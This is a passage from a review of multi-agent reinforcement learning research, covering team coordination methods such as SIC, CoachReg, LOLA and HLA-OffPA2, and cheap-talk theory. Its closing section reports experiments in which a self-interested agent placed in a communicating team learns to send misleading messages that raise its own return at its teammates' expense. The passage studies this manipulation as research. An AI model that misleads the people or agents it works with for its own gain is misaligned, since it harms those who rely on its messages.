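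Chen and colleagues first tested SIC on a version of rock-paper-scissors with two players on each team. Each player chooses "access" or "yield", and the four possible pairs of choices stand for rock, paper, scissors and well. Well beats one of the other options and loses to two, and a team can always get an equal or better result from another option. The best plan is to play rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. Teammates who randomise independently cannot do this, because each must sometimes choose "access", and when both do, the team plays the well option.

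In this game the loss from acting independently is small. Independent teammates do best by choosing "access" with probabilities 3/7 and 1/3, and an opponent that knows these probabilities can win by an average of 1/21 of a point per round. After training with SIC, the teams used the three good options about equally often and almost never played the fourth, "well". They also beat teams of independent learners on average.

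The evidence from predator-prey is weaker. Against the same MADDPG prey, two MADDPG predators scored 3.32 ± 0.47 with SIC and 3.07 ± 0.65 without it. With four predators and four prey, the scores were 42.2 ± 4.7 and 41.3 ± 3.9. SIC improved the average score of MADDPG predators against all four types of prey in both versions, but the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues added SIC to COMA, the two-predator team did worse against two of the four types of prey, which does not support their claim that SIC gives stable improvements across methods.

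The reported effect was larger in 10,000 games that all began from the same positions. MADDPG predators made 3,806 catches with SIC and 3,068 without it, an increase of 24 per cent, but results from one starting layout may not hold for others. Predators can see one another's positions and adjust as they move, so a shared signal may be less useful than in a one-step game.

A shared secret is more clearly useful when teammates have to communicate in front of an opponent. In another of Lowe and colleagues' games, a speaker sends one of two messages to a listener while an eavesdropper watches. The teammates share a random key that the eavesdropper does not have. With MADDPG on both sides, the listener recovered the message 96.5 per cent of the time and the eavesdropper 52.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the team used DDPG instead, it did not learn to use the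 key effectively, and the listener succeeded 65.3 per cent of the time and the eavesdropper 64.3 per cent.

Lowe and colleagues also trained agents with two or three alternative policies and picked one at random for each episode. All teammates used the same choice, so it worked much like a shared signal. In physical deception, an opponent with several policies spent an average of 5.55 steps at the target against a team with one policy and 4.44 against a team with several. When the opponent had one policy, giving the team several reduced the opponent's time at the target much less, from 4.25 steps to 4.10.

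### Predictable teammates and a temporary coach

Roy and colleagues tried to make coordinated behaviour easier to discover. They illustrate the idea with two agents that can move along a chain only if both choose the same direction. In the ordinary version, the result of each agent's choice depends on what the other chooses. The agents learned much faster in a modified version where the second agent chooses whether to match or oppose the first, so that opposing always leaves them where they are.

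Their first method, TeamReg, encourages a similar structure in more complicated games. During training, each agent predicts its teammates' actions from its own observation. TeamReg penalises an agent for wrong predictions and for actions its teammates fail to predict.

Their second method, CoachReg, gives every agent several modes of behaviour. During training, a coach that sees all the observations picks one mode for the whole team. The agents learn to act well in that mode and to pick the same mode from their own observations. The coach is absent after training, but the agents still tend to switch modes together.

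The table shows average returns, with standard errors from ten training runs. Both new methods build on MADDPG.

| Task | DDPG | MADDPG | TeamReg | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover three landmarks | 133 ± 12 | 159 ± 6 | 216 ± 12 | 210 ± 12 |
| Bounce a ball towards a target | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Reach separate landmarks while tied together | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
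| Chase a prey that follows a fixed rule | 727 ± 87 | 834 ± 80 | 917 ± 90 | 949 ± 54 |

CoachReg did well on all four tasks, although it had no clear advantage in the chase. MADDPG agents that shared a single policy scored 980 in that task without any coordination method, probably because two predators making similar moves can squeeze the prey into a corner. In the landmark task, agents with several modes but no coach scored 221, so CoachReg's gain there did not depend on the agents switching modes together.

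In a football game against rule-based opponents, three attackers trained with CoachReg averaged a return of 0.088, compared with 0.004 for MADDPG and 0.006 for TeamReg. Every method faced the same opponents, so the comparison is fairer than in many predator-prey experiments. CoachReg was the only method that learned to score reliably, though its return was still low.

TeamReg hurt performance when the agents' goals differed. In the task with tied agents, where each has its own landmark to reach, it halved MADDPG's return. One possible reason is that predictable behaviour, which helps a partner with the same goal, gives an advantage to a partner with a different one. Predictability could also help an outside opponent whose observations are similar to the teammates'. The chase does not test this, because its prey could not learn to exploit the predators' habits.

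### Assuming that teammates will help

Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make agents more optimistic about their teammates, as hysteretic Q-learning does, but by altering the actions from which the critic learns. Their method, F2DDPG, shifts each teammate's recorded action in the direction that raises the agent's critic estimate and each opponent's in the direction that lowers it. An action a becomes a + δ‖a‖g/‖g‖ for a teammate and a − δ‖a‖g/‖g‖ for an opponent, where g is the direction in which the estimate rises fastest and δ sets the size of the shift relative to the original action.

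Ryu and colleagues tested F2DDPG in predator-prey games where one prey was three times as fast as the predators. In games that also had slower prey, the fast one was worth ten times as much as a slower one. With five predators, F2DDPG teams caught the fast prey at least once in 32.5 per cent of test episodes, compared with 14.5 per cent for MADDPG. With seven predators, the figures were 71.8 and 56.3 per cent. With three predators, every method succeeded in less than 4 per cent of episodes, too few to distinguish between them.

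M3DDPG, an earlier method that treats all other agents as hostile, did no better than MADDPG with five or seven predators. Shifting actions in random directions raised success with five predators only to 18.8 per cent, which suggests that correctly distinguishing teammates from opponents helped. But the experiments used only four training runs, and the five-predator result for F2DDPG varied by more than 11 percentage points between them. The prey also learned during training, so the fast prey facing F2DDPG teams may have been easier to catch than the prey facing other teams.

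### Rewards for exploring together

When a task requires several agents to act together, random exploration may never find the right joint behaviour. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) add a small exploration reward, called CCL, at each step. The method compares an agent's current observation with its previous one while holding its teammates' observations fixed. For each of the two, it counts how many of the agent's past observations are similar. What counts as similar depends on the whole team's observations.

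Aydeniz and colleagues describe the reward as higher when an agent's observation fits better with the rest of the team's behaviour. But their published algorithm reverses the sign of the comparison before calculating the final reward, so an agent earns more when its current observation is less familiar than its previous one. For example, the reward is about 1.31 if the current observation has 3 close matches and the previous one has 9, and about 0.31 if those counts are swapped. Rewarding novelty in this way may explain part of the algorithm's success.

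The clearest results come from a game without an opponent, in which several rovers must observe a distant point at the same time. When there is only one point, the team gets a reward of 1 if enough rovers reach it and 0 otherwise. Teams whose members were rewarded only for the novelty of their own observations failed to find the point, while CCL teams succeeded.

Aydeniz and colleagues then tested three teammates against one learning opponent in physical deception, predator-prey and keep-away, a game in which the opponent can push the teammates away from their target. The team received its game reward only at the end of each episode. CCL teams scored higher than teams with individual novelty rewards in all three games, and combining the two kinds of reward raised scores further. These results are training curves, so they have the same problem as Khadka and colleagues' comparisons. The rover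 game gives better evidence that CCL improves coordination, because the game's difficulty does not change as the team learns.

### Does a stronger opponent train a better team?

A strong opponent could improve a team by punishing its mistakes. In physical deception, for example, a team has little reason to cover both landmarks until the opponent learns to follow its members. But an opponent that is too strong may leave the team with hardly any rewards to learn from. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, predators caught prey twice their speed less than once every two episodes, and Ryu and colleagues' teams of three rarely caught the fast prey with any method.

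The deception results offer some support for the first possibility. MADDPG opponents were usually better than DDPG opponents at reaching the target, but teams also reached it more often against MADDPG opponents in three of four comparisons. With four landmarks, for instance, MADDPG teams succeeded in 81.5 per cent of trials against MADDPG opponents and 69.6 per cent against DDPG opponents. Lowe and colleagues do not specify whether each pair trained together or met only for the test, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

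Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how the team learns. In Khadka and colleagues' deception game, MADDPG teams did worse as the opponent improved, while evolved teams found effective responses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, predators and prey made alternating gains. This pattern resembled an arms race, but it does not show that the final predators were better than earlier ones, because they might have kept adjusting to the latest prey and forgotten how to catch earlier prey.

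The variety of training opponents may matter as much as their strength. The frozen runner in Qu and colleagues' experiment had been trained against chasers, yet teams that trained only against it still did badly against another runner. None of these experiments isolates the effect of strength, which would require training teams against weak, medium and strong opponents, then testing all the teams against the same new opponents.

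### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use these games but have changed the rules, so their results cannot be ranked directly. *TransAM* (2025) and *SLICR* (2026) train the prey instead of the predators, so they measure how well one self-interested agent copes with different teams. *PACT* (2025) trains predators against a prey with a fixed escape policy. The table summarises these and the two other predator-prey experiments from 2026.

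| Study | Who learns | Who they face | When the predators score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TransAM* | One prey | Three predators | Several predators make the catch; a catch by one predator costs them a point |
| *PACT* | Predators | A prey with a fixed escape policy | At least two predators touch the prey at once, with extra rewards for getting closer |
| Qu and colleagues | Two chasers | A trained runner whose policy no longer changes | Either chaser touches the runner |
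| Aydeniz and colleagues | Three predators | A prey that is also learning | A predator touches the prey, but the reward comes at the end of the episode |
| *SLICR* | One prey | Three predators with fixed or trained strategies | The game's usual rewards apply |

A team's high score under one of these rules is weak evidence of how it would do under another. A lone predator gets no credit for a catch in *PACT*'s version and loses a point in *TransAM*'s, whereas in Qu and colleagues' version one good chaser can earn the reward for both. A partner that does nothing would therefore be a serious problem in the first two versions but might go unnoticed in the third. Qu and colleagues did find that chasers trained with independent PPO often left the chasing to their partner.

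MADDPG, which dates from 2017, is also no longer the usual standard for comparison. Aydeniz and colleagues build their method on MAPPO, and Qu and colleagues compare theirs with independent PPO, which they call the current scalable baseline. These choices do not establish which method produces the best predators or the most deceptive team. *SLICR*'s sets of fixed and trained strategies are closer to the comparison needed, but they test prey against teams of predators and would have to include varied prey to rank the teams.

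## Learning that anticipates teammates' updates

MADDPG agents can get stuck at the gray landmark because each update changes only one agent's action. With learning anticipation, an agent also accounts for another agent's next update, so a move to a green landmark can become worthwhile if its partner is likely to follow. But the first of these methods, which researchers designed for players with separate rewards, can make coordination between teammates worse.

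### Predicting and influencing another agent's update

Suppose agent 1's policy depends on parameters θ₁ and agent 2's on θ₂, and their expected returns are V₁ and V₂. In plain gradient ascent, agent 1 moves θ₁ a small step along the gradient ∇₁V₁, the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays fixed. Agent 2 moves θ₂ in the same way to raise V₂, treating θ₁ as fixed. Each agent therefore responds to a policy that the other is about to change.

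In 2010, Zhang and Lesser proposed a method later called Look-Ahead. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's next step as Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η, the prediction length, is the assumed size of the step. It then improves its own policy against agent 2's predicted parameters, θ₂ + Δθ₂, instead of its current ones, θ₂. Agent 1 treats the predicted step as something it cannot change.

What one agent learns depends on how the others behave. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its own update will alter another agent's next learning step. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a teammate.

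| Method | Direction in which agent 1 moves θ₁ | Meaning of the last term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | ∇₁V₁ | Improve against agent 2's current policy |
| Look-Ahead | ∇₁V₁ + (∇₂₁V₁)ᵀΔθ₂ | Correct for where agent 2 is about to be |
| LOLA | ∇₁V₁ + (∇₂₁V₁)ᵀΔθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁ | Steer agent 2's step in a direction that benefits agent 1 |

Self-interested agents can benefit from influencing each other, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that plain learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners developed tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Defecting against such a player soon lowers the defector's own reward, so each agent gives the other a reason to cooperate. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018)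 found in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that Look-Ahead agents, which do not try to influence each other, mostly defected.

### Why mutual influence can misfire

Teammates already want the same outcome, so they do not need to change each other's incentives. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) shows that anticipating each other's updates can then stop them from coordinating. The paper analyses a game in which two teammates each choose option 1 or option 2 and lose points if their choices differ.

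Suppose the team earns 1 point for a match and loses 9 for a mismatch. Agent 1 chooses option 1 with probability 1/2 + x, and agent 2 chooses it with probability 1/2 + y. The team's expected reward is 20xy − 4. Agent 2's gradient is 20x, so with a prediction length of 0.1, agent 1 predicts that y will increase by 2x. Look-Ahead replaces y with y + 2x in agent 1's gradient. LOLA instead differentiates 20x(y + 2x) with respect to x, which includes the effect of x on the prediction.

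| Method | Agent 1's gradient | Value when x = 0.1 and y = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 20y | −2 |
| Look-Ahead | 20y + 40x | 2 |
| LOLA | 20y + 80x | 6 |

In the last column, agent 1 chooses option 1 60 per cent of the time and agent 2 chooses it 40 per cent of the time. Under plain ascent, agent 1 moves towards option 2 and agent 2 towards option 1, so the gap between them closes. Under Look-Ahead, agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will raise its probability of choosing option 1 to 60 per cent, so it moves further towards option 1. Agent 2 makes the opposite prediction and moves towards option 2. The agents end up choosing different options every time. LOLA produces the same result with a push three times as strong.

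Let g be the difference between the rewards for a match and a mismatch, which is 10 here. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that Look-Ahead can lead to permanent mismatches when g is greater than 1/(2η), and LOLA when g is greater than 1/(4η). With η = 0.1, these limits are 5 and 2.5. Plain ascent avoids permanent mismatches for any g. However, agents that start exactly balanced, as in the table, meet at 50 per cent and need a small disturbance to move them towards one option.

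Teammates share the same V, so LOLA's two extra terms are equal and its correction is exactly twice as large as Look-Ahead's. LOLA's limit is therefore half of Look-Ahead's. The original version of LOLA left out the term it shares with Look-Ahead, so in a team of two it would produce the same update as Look-Ahead.

Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. If the riders apply forces x and y, the first has a loss of (x + y)² − 2x and the second a loss of (x + y)² − 2y. Each would like to pedal forwards, but they do badly if both push hard. Plain learners stop when x + y = 1. Each LOLA learner pushes harder because it predicts that the other will give way. With a step size of 0.1, LOLA learners stop at x + y = 4/3, and each has a loss 4/9 higher than if both had been plain learners with the same starting point.

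Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". The underlying inconsistency, described in *COLA* (2022), is that a LOLA agent assumes the other agent uses plain ascent even when both use LOLA. Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, weakens the third term in the table of methods whenever that term conflicts too strongly with Look-Ahead. This helps in the tandem game but protects teammates less in the matching game, where Look-Ahead itself fails if the predicted steps are too long.

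### Leaders and followers

Bighashdel and colleagues propose hierarchical learning anticipation (HLA), which assigns one teammate to lead and the other to follow. The leader makes a LOLA update, assuming that the follower uses plain ascent. The follower then improves its policy given the leader's planned new policy, without trying to influence the leader.

In the matching example, suppose agent 2 leads. Its gradient is 20x + 80y = −6, so it plans to move towards option 2. A step of 0.1 times that gradient would take its probability of choosing option 1 below zero, so it plans to choose option 2 every time. Agent 1 calculates its gradient against this plan and also moves towards option 2. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that HLA avoids permanent mismatches for any g and any prediction length.

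Plain ascent also avoids them, so this game does not show that HLA has an advantage. HLA does better when there is a safe option, as in the landmark game. Suppose the follower picks a landmark at random, so a leader that goes to left green can expect −6 points. The follower's gradient then points strongly away from right green. With a prediction length of 1/42, the leader predicts that the follower will choose left green with a probability of 52 per cent, gray with 48 per cent and right green with zero. The leader can now expect about 1.05 points from left green and 0.14 from gray. If both agents led, they could choose different greens by this reasoning and lose 20 points.

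Bighashdel and colleagues tested all four methods on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. They ran each method 500 times from random starting points, with a range of penalties, and chose the HLA leader at random. As the penalty grew, plain learners increasingly settled for the safe option, worth 2 points. Look-Ahead and LOLA agents sometimes ended in a permanent mismatch. HLA agents consistently earned the maximum of 10, whatever the penalty.

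These calculations use exact gradients from a known payoff table. Agents in a simulation have to estimate the gradients from experience, and teammates may have neural networks with thousands of parameters.

### Anticipating actions instead of parameters

OffPA2, short for off-policy action anticipation, avoids predicting changes to a teammate's network. Bighashdel and colleagues introduced it in the paper that also contains the landmark game. It uses a central critic like MADDPG's, Q(s, a₁, a₂), where s is the situation. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2's action will change by

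Δa₂ = η̂∇₂Q₂(s, a₁, a₂),

where ∇₂ now refers to agent 2's action and η̂ sets the size of the predicted change. Agent 1 then improves its policy using the critic's estimate for a₁ and a₂ + Δa₂. An action in these games has at most five numbers, so the prediction is much simpler than one about a whole network. The critic is also a smooth function that the program can differentiate repeatedly, even if the game's own rules do not allow this.

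Bighashdel and colleagues justify the shortcut by showing that a small step in agent 2's parameters moves its action approximately in the direction ∇₂Q₂. They treat the size of this movement as a single number, which is correct for one-dimensional actions. With several dimensions, converting parameters to actions can also change the direction, so the proof does not fully cover most of the games they test. The proof also requires η̂ to be small, but how small depends on the teammate's parameters, which the method is meant to do without. In practice, the researchers choose η̂ by trial and error.

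The team version, HLA-OffPA2, ranks agents by influence instead of at random. An agent's "shaping capacity" measures how strongly a small change in its action would alter its teammates' predicted changes, with more weight on changes that matter more for the team's return. In the matching game, the agent with the stronger preference therefore becomes the leader. An agent that chooses option 1 with probability 70 per cent has twice the shaping capacity of one that chooses it with 40 per cent, because its probability is twice as far from one half.

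With three teammates, each round of training works from the top of the ranking down:

1. The leader predicts how the lowest-ranked agent will change its action, then how the middle agent will respond to that change. It updates its own policy with both predictions in mind.
2. The middle agent takes the leader's new action as given, predicts the lowest-ranked agent's response and updates its policy.
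3. The lowest-ranked agent updates its policy in response to the other two agents' new actions.

The program recalculates the ranking throughout training. Afterwards there are no leaders or followers, and each agent acts on its own observations.

### Tests with self-interested agents

Bighashdel and colleagues first applied the OffPA2 approach to Look-Ahead and LOLA in games without teams. They compared the results with DiCE, an earlier technique that predicts parameter changes by sampling extra rounds of play.

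In a two-player game where plain learners circle the equilibrium without reaching it, Look-Ahead finished an average of 0.03 from the equilibrium with OffPA2 and 0.09 with DiCE, a small difference given the variation between runs. None of the three MADDPG variants converged. Anticipation added 13 per cent to training time with OffPA2 and 106 per cent with DiCE.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA scored −2.08 with OffPA2 and −2.16 with DiCE. Bighashdel and colleagues do not specify whether these scores are the sum of both players' rewards. If they are, they indicate almost full cooperation, because mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round.

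The difference was clearer in the Exit-Room game, a version of the same dilemma in which agents see images of a room. Together they do best by leaving through doors on the right, but each has an incentive to go left. The table gives scores on a scale from the lowest to the highest reward at each level.

| Level | Number of states | LOLA with OffPA2 | LOLA with DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
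| 2 | About 51,000 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 3 | About 11 million | 0.93 | 0.56 |

OffPA2 kept most of its performance as the game became more complicated, but it was sensitive to the prediction length. At level 3, a value of 0.1 was too small for anticipation to have any effect, while 1.3 made learning unstable.

### Tests with teams

The landmark game, which Bighashdel and colleagues call the particle-coordination game, tests HLA-OffPA2 on the problem the method was designed to solve. Two agents have 25 steps to approach a landmark and cannot see each other, so they must learn a convention for which green landmark to choose. Over five runs of 100,000 episodes, only HLA-OffPA2 consistently reached the best outcome. MADDPG agents sometimes found it by chance, but in other runs the penalty for a mismatch kept them at the gray landmark.

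The researchers then tested the method on the three games from Lowe and colleagues and on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each MuJoCo task, two agents controlled different joints of one robot. The physical deception and predator-prey games each had two teammates and one self-interested agent.

The scores below are each team's reward, rescaled so that 0 is the result of single-agent training (DDPG) and 1 is the result of a version of MADDPG with central control during both training and play. CPG-MADDPG updates policies using all agents' current actions instead of recorded ones. In PR2-MADDPG, each agent also reasons about how others would respond to its action, but not about how they learn. The "random ranks" version of HLA-OffPA2 assigns ranks at random and never changes them.

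| Game | MADDPG | CPG-MADDPG | PR2-MADDPG | HLA-OffPA2, random ranks | HLA-OffPA2, ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Physical deception | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predator-prey | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
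| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

HLA-OffPA2 scored highest among the decentralised methods in every game. In physical deception, it closed 83 per cent of the gap between single-agent training and central control, compared with 61 per cent for MADDPG. In predator-prey, it more than doubled MADDPG's score but closed less than half the gap.

Random ranks account for roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the improvement over MADDPG, so having a hierarchy appears to matter more than choosing the right leader. The remaining gain may come from ranking by influence or from letting the ranking change during training, since the random ranks were fixed. A comparison with random ranks that change would separate the two explanations.

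The scores are averages of five runs, and Bighashdel and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. The improvement of 0.22 in deception looks substantial, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between the two ranking methods could be due to chance. The influence ranking did better in all six games, which is some evidence that the difference is real.

Like Lowe and colleagues' scores between 0 and 1, these scores do not show the actual size of the gains. The similar improvements of 0.22 in deception and 0.23 in predator-prey therefore do not mean that anticipation helped equally in both games. A score of 1 is also not a true maximum, because central control still has to learn a good strategy.

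Bighashdel and colleagues always trained the self-interested agent with MADDPG, and they report no tests in which different teams faced the same trained opponents. Some of HLA-OffPA2's advantage in deception and predator-prey could therefore come from weaker opponents. For testing, they also chose the version of each model that did best on a separate set of 100 scenarios. If each version played against the opponent as it was at that point in training, this choice may have favoured versions that faced a weak opponent. Cooperative navigation and the landmark game have no opponent, so they give better evidence that HLA improves coordination itself.

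HLA-OffPA2 also had a prediction length, a setting absent from the MADDPG variants, which the researchers tuned separately for each game. The best values ranged from 0.003 in cooperative navigation to 0.04 in predator-prey. The researchers acknowledge that some values gave worse results than methods without anticipation, so plain MADDPG might be the better choice when this tuning isn't feasible.

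The method also needs an accurate central critic, because errors in the critic affect both an agent's prediction of its teammates' changes and its choice of response. *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that joint critics trained on recorded experience become less reliable as the number of agents grows, because the recorded actions cover a smaller share of the possible combinations. The HLA-OffPA2 experiments used teams of at most three agents, so they do not show whether the method would work in larger teams.

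### Work since 2025

Bighashdel and colleagues have released their code for HLA-OffPA2, but no independent replication of their results appears to have been published. They compared HLA-OffPA2 only with methods related to DDPG, so how it would perform against MAPPO or more recent methods is unknown.

Newer research has returned to the question of who should lead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, study agents that act in sequence, with each seeing the actions of those before it. They give an example with two players, A and B, in which A's reward comes first:

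| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses 2** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A moves first, it chooses 1, B responds with 1 and both get 40. If B moves first, it cannot safely choose 1, because A would respond with 2 and leave B with nothing. B therefore chooses 2, and both get 20.

Liu and colleagues argue that changing the order in which agents act normally changes the equilibrium. This does not apply to a team whose members see the whole situation and respond perfectly, because whoever moves first can choose its part of the best joint action and the others then do best by completing it. Yet order made a large difference in their experiments, even though all the agents shared a reward. With one order, an existing method called STEP scored only about 1,200 points on a MuJoCo task, far less than with other orders. This is probably because some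 orders are easier to learn or give agents more useful information when they act.

HPA trains a separate policy to choose the order in which agents act as the situation changes. With Half-Cheetah's joints divided into two groups, it averaged 5,176 points, while the next best method, HAPPO, averaged 4,502 and MAPPO averaged 2,980. On the equivalent Walker task, HPA scored 4,532, HAPPO 3,461 and MAPPO 2,971. In Half-Cheetah, HPA chose each of the two possible orders about half the time, although one worked better than the other when fixed. This supports the idea that the best leader can change. However, HPA requires agents to be able to see one another's actions before choosing their own, whereas HLA-OffPA2 agents need that information only during training.

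Most other recent work concerns self-interested agents. LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a second family of methods that avoids this limit. In M-FOS, for example, an outer learner adjusts an inner agent over many episodes and learns how its choices affect other agents' later behaviour.

Another method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more than two agents, continuous actions and partial observations, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). It changes the "advantage" used in training, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent's earlier actions have gone well for it, the method gives extra weight to actions that benefit the other agents. When two teammates have the same advantage estimates, this change can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the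 usual learning signal, so it gives them no direct way to identify a better joint plan that requires both to change their actions.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use machine learning to find the update rule itself. Their method, DUOS, trains a network to adjust an agent's policy after each match, using only the agent's own rewards and the actions it has observed. The network is trained to achieve a high average return over a "lifetime" of 100 matches. Once trained, it does not need the opponent's rewards, parameters or learning method, which LOLA normally requires. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five two-player games, and also when entrants played copies of themselves. When DUOS trained against copies of itself, however, both copies were credited with their average return. This in effect made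 them a team during that part of the training, which probably helped them learn to cooperate.

A self-interested agent that uses one of these methods could be a harder test for a team than the MADDPG outsiders in the HLA-OffPA2 experiments. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents earned more than plain learners when the two met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. HLA-OffPA2's hierarchy covers only teammates, so the team does not predict how the outsider will learn. An outsider that predicted the team's updates might steer both teammates by influencing the leader, since the follower adjusts to the leader's plan. Testing this would require training the same team against outsiders that are plain learners and against outsiders that use a shaping method.

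## Experiments with one self-interested member in a communicating team

If teammates act on the messages they receive, an outsider who can send messages may be able to steer the team with false information, without having to predict how it learns. Researchers have tested this by replacing one member of a communicating team with a self-interested agent.

### Why messages lose value as interests diverge

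Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, then the receiver chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be anywhere on a road 1,000 metres long. A scout can see the parcel, but the courier, who has to decide where to stop, cannot. The courier wants to stop at the parcel, while the scout wants the courier to stop 50 metres past it. If the courier believed reports of an exact position, the scout would add 50 metres to each one, so the courier has no reason to believe them.

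Rough reports can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the scout reports only whether the parcel is in the first 133 metres, between 133 and 467 metres, or beyond 467. The courier goes to the middle of the reported stretch, at 67, 300 or 733 metres. If the parcel is at exactly 133 metres, the scout wants the courier at 183, which is equally far from 67 and 300, so it gains nothing by lying. If the parcel is anywhere else, the true report brings the courier closest to where the scout wants it. The courier misses the parcel by 103 metres on average, compared with 250 if it ignores the scout and stops halfway along the road.

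If the scout wants the courier 100 metres past the parcel, only two reports are credible, one for each side of the 300-metre mark, and the average miss rises to 145 metres. If that distance is 250 metres or more, no report is credible.

Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibrium messages take this form under standard assumptions. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects part of the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. Similar interests do not guarantee useful communication, because there is always an equilibrium in which the messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them.

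Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, studied the same question with learning agents. In their game, the sender and the receiver have different targets on a circle, and the receiver picks a point. The angle between the targets ranges from 0 degrees, where the agents have the same interests, to 180, where their interests are opposed. Without communication, the receiver misses each target by 90 degrees on average, so the two errors add up to 180. Even with perfect communication, they add up to at least the angle between the targets. Communication can therefore reduce the agents' total error by at most 180 degrees minus that angle.

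Agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted. They communicated in proportion to how closely their interests aligned, broadly as the cheap-talk model predicts.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. If the targets are 120 degrees apart and a message leads the receiver straight to the sender's target, the receiver misses its own target by 120 degrees and would have done better to ignore the message. So evidence that messages change an agent's actions does not show that the agent benefits from them. In a negotiation game, the researchers found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it.

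Competition with outsiders may have the opposite effect on messages within a team. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) reports that teams communicated better when they competed with another team. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the teams in that experiment do not compete for the same reward.

### Replacing one member of a trained team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), six agents cover a 24 by 24 grid in which 40 per cent of the cells contain obstacles. An agent earns a point whenever it enters a cell that no agent has covered. It sees only its surroundings and tracks only its own coverage, so it needs messages to learn where the others have been. Each agent encodes its observation as a list of numbers and sends it to the agents within range, which combine it with other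 messages and pass the result on.

Training had three stages:

1. The agents learned for 20 million steps to maximise the sum of everyone's points, which made them a team.
2. A self-interested agent replaced one member and learned for 40 million steps to maximise its own points. The other members' policies stayed fixed.
3. The other members resumed training with the self-interested agent present.

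In the second stage, the self-interested agent n changes its parameters θₙ in the direction

E[Σⱼ ∇ₙ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ],

where πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given all agents' observations z, and Aₙ is agent n's own advantage. The sum includes the teammates' actions because agent n's messages affect them. Training therefore strengthens any message that leads a teammate to do something that benefits the sender. This calculation requires access to the teammates' networks, which an outsider might not have in practice.

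Blumenkamp and Prorok repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In split coverage, six agents start in the left half of a divided map and earn points only in the right half, which they enter through a single cell. In path planning, 16 agents move around a warehouse-like grid where no two can occupy the same cell. Each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal, up to 50.

The table gives the average return per agent over 100 episodes. "Team" refers to the loyal members only.

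| Task | Whose return | No outsider, no messages | No outsider, messages | Silent outsider | Communicating outsider | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 63.2 | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Outsider | | | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 38.9 | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Outsider | | | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 22.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
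| | Outsider | | | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The ability to send messages raised the outsider's return by 128 per cent in the first task, 229 per cent in the second and 112 per cent in the third. Each loyal member lost 13.0, 12.7 and 19.1 points in those tasks. The loss in the first task was more than three times the 3.9 points that messages had added to the loyal team's average there.

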